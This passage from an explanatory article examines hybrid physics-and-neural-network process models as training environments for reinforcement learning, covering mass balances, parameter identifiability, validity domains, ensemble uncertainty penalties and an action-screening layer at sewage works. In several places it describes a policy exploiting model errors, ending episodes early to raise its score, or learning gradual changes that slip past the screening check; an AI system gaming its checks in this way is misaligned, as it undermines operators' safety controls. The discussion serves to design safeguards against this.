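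Kay and colleagues also assumed that the methanol forms mainly from carbon monoxide rather than carbon dioxide. They did not expect this assumption to affect performance, because the learned part of the model can adapt to whatever the equations leave out. That may be true for predictions close to the tested conditions, but beyond them the learned part may fail to compensate, as with the hybrid river models.

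### Balances that the measurements contradict

A correct law can also conflict with the data. Suppose the tank's feed contains 1 mole of A per litre and the true steady concentrations are 0.23 for A and 0.77 for B. The instrument measuring B reads 5 percent low and shows 0.73, so the measurements add up to only 0.96. The hybrid's predictions must add up to 1. If both measurements carry equal weight, its best fit is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The faulty reading of B has caused an error in A as well, and the fitted rate constant is about 10 percent too low.

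A data-driven surrogate would reproduce the readings, 0.23 and 0.73. It would also match further readings from the same instruments better than the hybrid would, even though the hybrid's value for B is closer to the truth. Part of the accuracy that a hybrid seems to lose by obeying a conservation law may therefore be accuracy in reproducing a sensor's error. However, if some of the product leaves through a leak or an unmetered pipe, the balance is incomplete and the hybrid's prediction is wrong.

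Hydrologists have measured this cost on a large scale. The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that neural networks might predict rivers better than traditional models because rainfall and flow data often do not balance, and a network need not make them balance. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested the idea on 530 river basins in the United States, using two sets of rainfall data that disagree about how much rain fell. They compared an ordinary LSTM, a version that conserves water at every time step, and a conventional model of soil moisture and runoff. The median scores, for which 1 is perfect, were:

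| Rainfall data | LSTM | LSTM that conserves mass | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The constraint made almost no difference to these medians, whose margins of error are 0.01 to 0.03. On another standard score, with the Daymet data, the ordinary LSTM did better in 323 basins and the constrained one in 208. With the NLDAS data, the constrained LSTM did better in 282 basins and the ordinary one in 249. Frame and colleagues conclude that forcing the balance to close does some harm, but explains only a small part of the conventional model's disadvantage.

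The constraint appears to account for a larger part of the gap between the LSTM and the conventional model on one of the paper's own measures, mutual information. This measures how much a prediction reduces uncertainty about the observed flow. With Daymet, it was 0.40 for the LSTM, 0.37 for the constrained version and 0.33 for the conventional model, so the constraint accounts for 0.03 of the 0.07 gap. With NLDAS, the constraint accounts for 0.02 of a 0.05 gap.

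The constrained LSTM also had some leeway in balancing rainfall against river flow. Some of its internal stores hold water that never reaches the river, to represent evaporation and losses to groundwater. The model can send surplus rain there, but it cannot create rain that the gauges missed. Daymet probably overstates rainfall in the eastern United States, and the constrained LSTM handled this better than the conventional model, which predicted far too much flow there. In the earlier tank model, the term s for unknown by-products allows the same one-sided adjustment.

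Hydrologists still disagree about how far such results generalise. Water-balance constraints seem to help more in models of a single basin than in models trained on hundreds of basins, and they can make predictions of extreme floods less accurate. Modelling an industrial plant is usually more like modelling a single basin, because the owner has records only from that plant.

### Fitting physical and learned parameters together

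The data may not determine every part of a hybrid model, even if the equations are right and the balances close. Suppose the tank's rate is a textbook formula plus a learned correction, r = k C_A + δ_NN, and the true rate at 444 kelvin is 0.38 C_A. The model fits equally well with k = 0.38 and no correction, or with k = 0.30 and a correction of 0.08 C_A. Engineers call parameters non-identifiable when different values give the same predictions for all available data.

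The two versions predict different rates as soon as a policy changes the temperature. At 464 kelvin the Arrhenius equation multiplies k by 2.34. If the correction stays the same, the first version predicts a rate of 0.89 C_A and the second 0.78 C_A. One remedy is to penalise the size of δ_NN in the training loss, so that the physical formula accounts for as much of the data as it can. Too strong a penalty would keep the network from correcting real errors in the formula.

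Adding true knowledge can create the same problem. Kailasanathan, Sivaram and Mansouri (2025), in *Cell culture process dynamics and metabolic flux distributions using hybrid models*, included separate rates of growth and death in one of their models:

dX/dt = μ_g X − μ_d X + inflow − outflow

X is the density of living cells, and a network supplies both the growth rate μ_g and the death rate μ_d. Only the difference between these rates affects X. A growth rate of 0.8 per day with a death rate of 0.1 gives the same curve as 1.0 with 0.3, so measurements of living cells cannot separate the two rates. The model with separate rates did worse than a simpler one that learned only the net rate.

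According to Schweidtmann and colleagues, engineers usually fit the physical constants first, freeze them, and then train the network, sometimes readjusting the constants at the end. This is manageable but may miss the best overall fit. Fitting everything at once often leaves the problem without a unique solution and takes a lot of manual tuning, but it can still be worthwhile. In *Integrated hybrid modelling of lignin bioconversion*, estimating the changing growth rate and training the network in one step rather than two made a hybrid model of a simulated bioprocess more accurate under new conditions.

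More parameters also make it easier for a model to overfit, or fit the noise in its training data. Baldan, Blauth and colleagues (2023) warn of this in *Continuous Synthesis of Diazo Acetonitrile*, a study of an unstable compound that can explode. Their network for the compound's decomposition rate has 21 weights, even with three inputs and only four hidden neurons, while the Arrhenius equation has two constants.

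*Hybrid deep modeling of a CHO-K1 fed-batch process* (2023) describes an earlier comparison in which Bayer and colleagues fitted a hybrid and a mechanistic model of a cell culture to different subsets of the data. The hybrid was more accurate every time, but its accuracy varied more with the subset used. With few batches, an engineer who fits a hybrid only once may therefore get an unusually good or bad model by chance.

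### Computing time

Training a hybrid through its differential equations is slow because the solver must compute each simulated batch step by step, so the time steps cannot be split across processors. Training can also settle on a poor solution, so engineers repeat it from several random starting points, which can run in parallel. *Hybrid deep modeling of a CHO-K1 fed-batch process* used ten starts for each of its simpler networks. Its deeper networks took about 32 percent more processor time but cut the test error by 24 percent.

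Physics can also shorten training if it reduces the amount of data needed. *From Grey-Box to Green-Box* (Bradley, Jones et al., 2026) studied models that monitor bridges and other structures, and found that grey-box models often reached the required accuracy with less data, and so in less time. It mostly used Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so halving the data cuts the time to about an eighth. A neural network would gain less, and physics-informed neural networks tend to take longer to train than ordinary ones because they evaluate the physical equations throughout training. The study also included only cases where physics had already improved the predictions, so its results do not show how often physics saves time.

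For reinforcement learning, the time per simulated step usually matters more than the time spent fitting the model, because the model is fitted once and the policy then uses it for up to millions of steps. Sobhani and colleagues warn that models that combine complex differential equations with neural networks are slow enough to restrict their use as simulation environments.

For the tank, a surrogate can predict the state 25 seconds ahead with one network evaluation. A hybrid might divide the 25 seconds into ten shorter steps, and the common fourth-order Runge-Kutta solver evaluates the network four times in each, or 40 times in all. If an evaluation takes a tenth of a millisecond, a million environment steps take roughly 100 seconds with the surrogate and a little over an hour with the hybrid.

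An hour is acceptable for a single training run, but engineers usually train more than once, and fifty runs with different rewards and settings would take more than two days on one processor. The difference in speed is often reduced because the hybrid's network is smaller, but it grows when reactions are fast. The solver then needs shorter steps to stay accurate, so the simulation slows down most near a runaway.

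Using simpler physics can save time. Baldan and colleagues had a detailed model of the flow in their reactor, but put the network into a simpler one that leaves out diffusion and the link between pressure and velocity, partly because it takes less computation to solve. An engineer who does this for a training environment has to check that the omitted effects don't matter for any action the policy can take.

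### Labour and upkeep

Experts need time to write a mechanistic model and to validate it extensively, as Mariana Albino, first author of a review of fermentation models, explains in *How hybrid models could accelerate process scaleup*, an article in the biotechnology magazine GEN. The article describes hybrids as faster to build because the network replaces the equations that would take longest to work out. A hybrid still takes more work than a surrogate, because someone has to decide which equations to trust, find values for constants such as the heat of reaction, and check whether the network is masking a mistake.

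Modelling work continues after the model is built, because plants change. A catalyst ages, deposits build up on the tank wall, or the owner switches suppliers. According to *Model-Enabled Knowledge Transfer Across Cell Lines, Culture Scales and Conditions*, engineers typically have to refit much of a mechanistic model of a cell culture when they change the cell line, vessel size or operating conditions. Krist Gernaey, a co-author of Albino's review, says that many mechanistic models cannot handle a yield that changes during a run, and that hybrids are especially useful for processes that change slowly.

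Updating a hybrid can take less data if the engineer knows what has changed. After fouling, re-estimating the heat-transfer constant UA from a few days of temperature readings may be enough. A surrogate would need new data from the fouled plant across its whole operating range.

Automatic updates are riskier. Schweidtmann and colleagues describe controllers that keep the physical equations fixed and retrain only the learned part with live data. If the tank wall fouls and only the reaction-rate network can change, the model still includes the old, stronger cooling. Retraining to match the measured temperature then makes the network overestimate the heat the reaction releases. The model fits the data again, but its predictions will be wrong when the policy changes the jacket temperature.

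Updating a model also means balancing old data against new. A model retrained only on recent data can lose what it learned from earlier conditions, as happened to the office policy when the weather turned warm. Retraining on all the data avoids this but takes longer each time and gives weight to records from before the plant changed. Schweidtmann and colleagues found little research on this problem for hybrid models and left open whether fixed equations make updates more stable or prevent the model from adapting.

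### How much data does the physics save?

Against these costs stands the saving in data. GEN reports Albino's summary of a comparison by Harini Narayanan and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company DataHow. They trained models of a cell culture with different amounts of built-in knowledge and counted the runs each needed to predict conditions within the range of its data:

| Model | Training runs needed |
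|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10, with a larger error than the others |
| Hybrid with balances or rates per cell | 30 |
| Hybrid with reaction formulas, or separate growth and death rates | 50 |
| Data-driven | 50 |

Outside that range, even 50 runs were not enough for the data-driven model. One of the hybrids did best, and the mechanistic model also did well.

Whether saving 20 runs justifies the extra labour depends on what a run costs. If a small culture costs $500, the saving is $10,000, which pays for 100 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. That may or may not be enough to build and check the hybrid. If each run of a pilot reactor costs $20,000, the saving is $400,000, and the labour cost hardly matters. If the plant already has years of varied records, more data of the same kind cost almost nothing, and adding physics is worthwhile only if it improves predictions that those records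 can't support.

### How much physics to include

In Narayanan's comparison, the hybrids with the most built-in knowledge needed as many runs as the model with none. Kailasanathan and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from 33 real cultures of Chinese hamster ovary cells, which drug makers use to produce proteins. They built five models, each with more physics than the one before, and tested them on five cultures that they had held out:

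| Knowledge built in | Mean squared error (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 |
| The network predicts rates of change, which the model adds up over time | 5.5 |
| The same, plus inflow and outflow | 5.0 |
| The same, with reaction rates proportional to the number of living cells | 2.5 |
| The same, plus separate growth and death rates | 3.5 |

Assuming that twice as many cells consume twice as much halved the error that remained after the mass balance was added. Adding cell death then made the predictions worse, even though it is a real process. The difference between 2.5 and 3.5 may be partly chance, because there were only five test cultures, but Narayanan's comparison supports the same conclusion. Neither result shows that the fourth model would also be the best training environment, because Kailasanathan and colleagues did not test the models outside the range of their data.

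According to a summary by Schweidtmann and colleagues, Rogers and colleagues (2023) built three hybrid models of a fermentation and used them to predict the same process in a larger vessel. One model included minimal knowledge of the process, another included only the knowledge Rogers and colleagues were confident of, and the third included everything the literature suggested. The model with minimal knowledge did not fit acceptably and had by far the largest uncertainty. The model with everything was less accurate than the one with only trusted knowledge, but its stated uncertainty was smaller.

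That false confidence is a particular danger in a training environment, because engineers can use a model's uncertainty to keep a policy away from conditions where the model is unreliable. A doubtful equation that narrows the uncertainty without improving the predictions would let the policy into those conditions. In the tank, the material and energy balances are usually safe to include, as is a reaction rate that falls to zero when A runs out. The reaction order should come from laboratory tests that vary concentration and temperature separately. Without them, it is safer to let the network learn the effect of concentration and keep the policy within the concentrations the data cover.

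### When another kind of model is better

A data-driven model can be the better choice when a plant runs steadily and the policy will make only small adjustments. Sharma and Liu consider machine learning alone adequate for prediction in such a plant, and recommend hybrids for developing new processes, where extrapolation matters more. Training a policy also requires records that show what each action does. Records made under an existing controller may not show this, however many years they cover, as with the phosphate doses at Agtrup. A few weeks of deliberate, safe changes to the inputs can be more useful. A data-driven model is also preferable when important streams are unmeasured and nobody can say whether the balances should close.

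A fully mechanistic model is better when chemists already know the rate laws from laboratory work, when the constants stay stable, or when the plant has not been built yet, so there are no records to learn from. It needs the fewest runs, and each of its constants has a meaning that an engineer can check. The detailed simulator of Dow's polyol reactor was fully mechanistic. If an engineer adds a learned correction to such a model and the correction stays close to zero across varied test runs, the engineer can remove the network, because it adds only another possible source of error.

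## How can a hybrid training model be checked and its use restricted?

The easiest checks on a training environment require only the model and the plant's existing records. The most informative check requires a trained policy and new measurements, so engineers run it last. Because no check finds every harmful error, engineers also restrict which states a policy can reach while it learns.

### Balances over a long run

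The engineer first runs the model for several simulated hours with varied inputs. At every step, the material in the tank should equal the starting amount plus total inflow minus total outflow. This test finds sign errors, wrong units, solver steps that are too long, and learned corrections that create material.

Flow through a tank hides part of such an error. Suppose a correction adds 0.001 moles of B per litre at every 25-second step, or 0.0024 a minute. With a feed of 1 mole per litre and an average stay of 9 minutes, the outflow carries most of the excess away, and the total settles only 2 percent too high. With the feed and outlet shut, the same error adds 14 percent in an hour. The test should therefore include a closed tank, even if the plant never runs that way.

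In a serial hybrid with hard balances, which hold whatever the reaction rate, this check tests only the code and the solver.

### Deliberate changes to the inputs

Next, the engineer starts the model from a steady state, changes one input at a time, and looks at the direction, speed and final size of the response. The engineer can calculate some of the correct responses from the equations, but has to get others from trials on the plant. For example, at Skogestad's operating point, the jacket is 14 degrees cooler than the tank and removes about 4 megajoules of heat a minute, or roughly 0.3 megajoules a minute per degree. Warming the jacket by 10 degrees should therefore make the tank temperature rise by about 0.8 degrees a minute at first.

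The office study counted wrong-direction responses in this way and found many in an LSTM that predicted well. A model can be accurate and still respond wrongly if the controls account for little of the variation in the records. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) models the sewage works at Agtrup, where the earlier dosing policy was trained. The model's coefficients had an average magnitude of 6.24 for outside disturbances and 0.46 for the controls. These figures depend partly on how the model scales each quantity, but they suggest that an error in the effect of the controls might barely change the average prediction error.

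Checking only whether the model responds in the right direction would not catch the hybrid whose k_NN levels off at 350 kelvin, because a warmer jacket raises the temperature in that model, as it does in the plant. The model does not reproduce the plant's runaway, but no operator would run the trial that would reveal this.

### Operating regimes left out of the training data

A harder test than the usual random split is to hold out a whole regime, such as the hottest weeks or every batch made with one raw material. For the tank, the engineer could train on records up to 340 kelvin and test on those between 340 and 350. The true rate constant roughly doubles over that range, so a network that levels off at 340 would predict less than half the true rate at 350. That failure would show that this type of network can't be trusted to continue the curve, though not what the final model will do at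 355.

Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes*, applied such a test to seven batches from a citric acid crystalliser. They left out one batch at a time and used only the other six to choose the network's size and settings, so the test batch had no influence on the design. The loss combines the errors in temperature and mass:

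| Model | Training loss (× 10⁻²) | Loss on left-out batches (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical equations only | 2.77 | 3.32 ± 1.01 |
| Physical terms times a linear correction | 1.85 | 1.88 ± 0.61 |
| Physical terms times a network correction | 1.79 | 2.27 ± 1.96 |
| Networks in place of physical terms | 1.20 | 2.91 ± 2.77 |
| Learned curves for vapour pressure and steam temperature | 2.33 | 13.4 ± 2.49 |

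The model with the lowest training loss had more than twice that loss on new batches, while the linear correction did almost as well on new batches as on the training batches. With only seven batches and such wide variation between them, the order of the middle rows could be due to chance. Villumsen and colleagues also used the linear hybrid to predict when crystals would form. Its typical error was 6.7 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the physical equations alone, so the linear correction only modestly improved the prediction that operators need.

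Leaving out batches tests the model only on differences that have already occurred between batches. People ran all seven batches using much the same procedure, which a reinforcement learning policy may not follow.

### The trained policy's own trajectories

The last check measures the model's error where the policy actually takes the plant. Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, derive a formula that shows why this matters. With the same reward function in both, the gap between a policy's return in the model and on the plant is

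Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ Σ_t γ^t E[ V̂(ŝ_{t+1}) − V̂(s_{t+1}) ]

When the policy runs on the plant, the state and action at step t lead to s_{t+1}, while the model predicts ŝ_{t+1}. V̂ is the return the model predicts from a given state. A model error matters only if the policy encounters it, and only to the extent that V̂ differs between s_{t+1} and ŝ_{t+1}.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the model overstates the value of the next state by 2 points whenever the tank is hot. If the tank is hot in 0.1 percent of steps under the existing controller, the model overstates that controller's return by 0.2. For a policy that keeps the tank hot in 5 percent of steps, it overstates the return by almost 10.

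Voloshin and colleagues estimate the gap from old data by giving more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would do. This works only if the old data include every condition the policy visits. For example, the method can't estimate the gap at 355 kelvin if the plant has never run at that temperature.

The engineer can still measure how far the policy's simulated trajectories lie from the records, as Singh did for the walking robot. The next step is a series of short supervised runs on the plant, in which the model predicts the next few minutes from each measured state. The engineer should compare predictions with measurements over whole stretches as well as single steps, because the tolerable one-step error shrinks quickly as the horizon grows, as the safe-horizon result shows. Dann and colleagues also suggest comparing predicted and true returns for a set of held-out policies.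 They warn against checking only the best achievable return, since two models can have the same best return but different best policies.

This check applies only to the policy tested and the conditions on the test days. After further training, the policy can bring the plant into operating conditions that the test did not cover, and a week of supervised runs may not include a fouled wall or a heat wave.

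### Where the model is valid

A validity domain is the set of conditions in which engineers can trust a model's predictions. In *Bewertung und iterative Verbesserung von rigoros-empirischen Hybridmodellen*, a report on research from 2004 and 2005, Kahrs and Marquardt defined one for steady-state hybrid models and called it essential for optimising a process. Their 2007 paper used the convex hull of the training data as this domain and required the optimiser to stay inside it, according to *Obey validity limits of data-driven models through topological data analysis* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2021).

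A hybrid simulator has to check at every step that the inputs to its neural network are within the range where the network works. For r = k_NN(T) C_A, the input is the temperature of the mixture, and the range is 320 to 350 kelvin. Monitoring the plant's feed and jacket settings instead would reject an unusually high feed flow even if a warmer feed kept the tank at 340 kelvin, which is within the range. It could also accept a rich feed and a warm jacket that are each familiar from the records but together bring the tank to 356 kelvin, which is outside it.

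This rule assumes that the equations around the network are right. The second-order tank in the previous section had run only at 320 K with 1 mol/L of A and at 350 K with 0.5 mol/L, and its model was badly wrong at the untried combination of 350 K and 1 mol/L. If the reaction order is uncertain, the engineer should monitor concentration and temperature together.

The shape of the domain then matters. A box with separate limits for each quantity contains the dangerous combination of 350 kelvin and 1 mole per litre. The convex hull excludes it but includes the point halfway between the two clusters, 335 kelvin and 0.75 moles per litre, where the plant has never run. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues therefore look for gaps first. They imagine a growing ball around every data point and record when separate clusters merge and when holes form and fill. If large gaps persist, they replace the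 hull with a one-class support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary around the data:

f(x) = Σ_i α_i exp(−c ‖x − x_i‖²) − ρ

The x_i are recorded points on or outside the boundary, and training determines the weights α_i and the offset ρ. The constant c controls how closely the boundary follows the data. A point counts as inside the boundary if f(x) ≥ 0.

*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) still uses the convex hull but constructs it in a space with additional dimensions. On test problems with known answers, this routinely left a smaller gap between the predicted and true values at the chosen optimum than earlier domains did.

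A model can also change its behaviour at the boundary. Elsheikh, Ortmanns and colleagues (2023), in *Control of an Industrial Distillation Column Using a Hybrid Model*, add a network's correction e to the output y of a simplified physical model, with a weight g:

ỹ = y + g e

The weight depends on f, which is calculated from the network's inputs. The weight is close to 1 inside the domain and falls smoothly towards 0 outside it, where only the physical model remains. The controller also compares the network's recent predictions with measurements. If the predictions are more accurate than assuming a constant error, the new data enlarge the domain. Elsheikh and colleagues tested the method in predictive control of a detailed column simulator.

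The drawback of fading in a training environment is that once the correction is gone, the policy learns in the physical model with its errors uncorrected. A serial hybrid has no fallback unless the engineer supplies a textbook formula for k.

Bangi and Kwon (2023), in *Control Lyapunov-Barrier function-based predictive control using a deep hybrid model*, restrict the controller instead. *Hybrid Model-Based MPC with Guarantees on Stability and Applicability Domain* (2022), a conference abstract on the same approach, describes the steps. The training data define the domain where the model applies, and a proof bounds the model's error inside it. The controller then uses a single function to guide the plant towards its steady state and keep it inside the domain. The examples include a stirred tank. The guarantee applies to this predictive controller, and a reinforcement-learning policy would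 not gain it just by training in the same model.

### Penalties and early endings

Reinforcement learning usually imposes the restriction through the reward or the length of the episode. One method trains several copies of the model, an ensemble, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of missing data. The policy then learns from a reduced reward,

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

u(s, a) = max over i and j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖

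where f_i is the next state that copy i predicts, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Yu, Thomas and colleagues introduced this type of penalty in *MOPO* (2020), although they calculated u from the uncertainty that each copy reports for its own prediction. They proved that if the penalty is at least as large as the value lost to model error at every step, the penalised return cannot exceed the true one.

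*MOReL* (2020), by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, uses a threshold instead. If u exceeds it, the simulation moves to a halt state with a low reward and stays there. In practice, an engineer can end the episode and apply the penalty at once.

Both methods can stop an agent from exploiting the tank hybrid. Suppose three copies fit the records up to 350 kelvin. Above that, one levels off, one continues as a straight line and one rises exponentially. At 355 kelvin they predict that the reaction heats the mixture by 3.0, 4.1 and 4.3 degrees a minute, so over a 25-second step the highest and lowest predictions differ by about 0.5 degrees. If λ is 1 point per degree, the penalty is about 0.5 points per step, which exceeds the 0.3 points of reward that the warmer jacket adds. If the episode instead ends when the predictions differ by more than 0.2 degrees, it ends at about 352 kelvin.

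The final penalty must be larger than anything the policy could lose by continuing. In PC-Gym's tank, every reward is zero or negative, so with a small penalty a policy could score better by ending its episodes early.

Process engineers had already used disagreement between models. A 2019 study cited by Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues trained several models for a design problem and rejected designs on which they differed widely. Later reinforcement-learning methods are designed to avoid relying on such disagreement. *COMBO* (2021) lowers the policy's value estimates for simulated situations unlike the recorded data, and *RAMBO-RL* (2022) adjusts the model to reduce the policy's return while still fitting that data.

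### Copies that share a mistake

Neither method detects a mistake that all the copies share, such as a wrong rate law or the by-product missing from every copy of the earlier tank model. Suppose five networks each supply k_NN in the first-order law, r = k_NN(T) C_A, but the reaction is second order, with a true rate constant of 10.4 at 350 kelvin. To fit the records at 0.5 moles per litre, all five must learn a k_NN of about 5.2.

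A policy now enriches the feed until the tank holds 1 mole per litre at 350 kelvin:

| | Predicted rate |
|---|---|
| Five networks in the first-order law | 5.1 to 5.3 |
| True tank | 10.4 |

The copies agree to within 4 percent, but all of them are wrong by half. Because they agree, the penalty is close to zero. The temperature is also within the range of the training data, and the episode continues. Adding more copies or using different random starts would not help, since every copy is fitted to the same records through the same equation.

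The ensemble should therefore vary the physics as well as the weights. A copy with the second-order law fits the same records but predicts 10.4 in the enriched tank, so the ensemble's predictions now differ widely and the episode ends. This protects against rival laws that an engineer has thought of, such as a different reaction order or a possible by-product, but not against a mechanism nobody suspects.

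### Randomising the physical constants

If the form of an equation is right but its constants are uncertain, the engineer can vary them randomly during training, which Kubosawa and colleagues call domain randomisation. A hybrid model suits this method because the constants in its equations have physical meanings. For example, an engineer can halve the heat-transfer constant UA to represent a fouled wall, whereas a data-driven surrogate may have no parameter that corresponds to the wall.

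If fouling on the tank wall halves UA, a 10-degree change in jacket temperature initially changes the tank temperature by only 0.4 degrees a minute instead of 0.8. A policy trained only with a clean wall may react too late. Each value should normally stay fixed for a whole episode, because deposits do not form and disappear every 25 seconds, and the effects of rapid random changes would largely average out.

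The constants cannot all vary independently. If the heat of reaction and the reaction rate are each uncertain by 10 percent and both are drawn at their upper limits, the simulated reaction at Skogestad's operating point releases 75 megajoules a minute, although the plant's energy balance shows 62. A reactor with those constants could not have produced the plant's records. The engineer should draw the heat of reaction first and then refit the rate to the data, or draw both from a joint distribution such as the one Zheng and colleagues used for cell cultures.

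Wide ranges for the constants also reduce performance, because a policy that must keep every simulated tank below its temperature limit will run the real one cooler than necessary. Varying the constants also cannot correct an equation of the wrong form, such as a first-order law used where a second-order one is needed.

### Screening actions at a sewage works

The simulator that Simethy and colleagues built at Aalborg University comes with a check of its own predictions. Operators of sewage works want to save electricity by blowing less air into the tanks, but too little oxygen can cause spikes of nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. The simulator predicts what a proposed change would do, using an update of the form

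Δz = A z + B u + E w + d + h(z, u, w)

where z is an internal state, u the planned controls and w the outside disturbances. Training fits the matrices A, B and E, the offset d and the nonlinear term h. Each of three learned operating regimes has its own set, which also varies with recent conditions.

An engineer can see how much the controls contributed to a prediction, but the model's structure does not enforce a mass balance. The state consists of learned quantities, and no equation requires the nitrogen that enters the tank to leave, escape as gas or remain there.

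The structure barely reduced accuracy. On records from Avedøre, a works near Copenhagen, the structured model's average error over ten training runs was 1.08 percent higher than that of a black-box version. For a simpler structured version, whose matrices do not vary within a regime, it was 0.78 percent higher. Single runs of the simpler version ranged from 9 percent better to 17 percent worse than the black-box version, so the differences could be due to chance. At Agtrup, one of four black-box runs broke down on half its test periods, while the structured model completed them all.

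The decision layer first measures how far a proposal is from familiar conditions and actions. It then simulates the proposal once in full and again in segments, split where the controls or disturbances change most. A perfect model would give the same result both times. If one simulation stays below the nitrous oxide limit and another exceeds it, the layer rejects the proposal and reports the change where it split the simulation. In one example with a limit of 0.0465, the full simulation peaked at 0.0426 and the segmented one at 0.0549, while the true peak was 0.0599.

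A standard mechanistic simulator of a sewage works, run in low-oxygen scenarios, served as the ground truth. In 16-step simulations, the learned simulator approved an unsafe action in 187 cases. The decision layer stopped 93 of these and wrongly blocked 16 of 653 safe actions. Cuts at random moments stopped only 19 of the unsafe actions. In 24-step simulations, the decision layer stopped none of 194 false approvals.

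The study also shows that a validity domain alone does not reliably screen out unsafe proposals. In a replay of records from Avedøre, a rule that accepted any sufficiently familiar proposal had an unsafe acceptance rate of 26.6 percent. Requiring the segmented simulations to agree as well reduced the rate to 4.7 percent. The replay only labelled past situations, and neither rule was used to control a plant.

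Simethy and colleagues screen actions that operators propose, but do not train a policy in the simulator. Using the layer during training would be a harder test. They concede that an operator could evade it by avoiding abrupt changes, because it makes its cuts where the inputs jump. A policy that loses reward for each rejection could learn by trial and error to make the same gradual changes. Searching for the cuts that put the most strain on a prediction is a stronger defence, and it stopped 130 of the 187 false approvals. However, the simulator would have to repeat that search throughout training.
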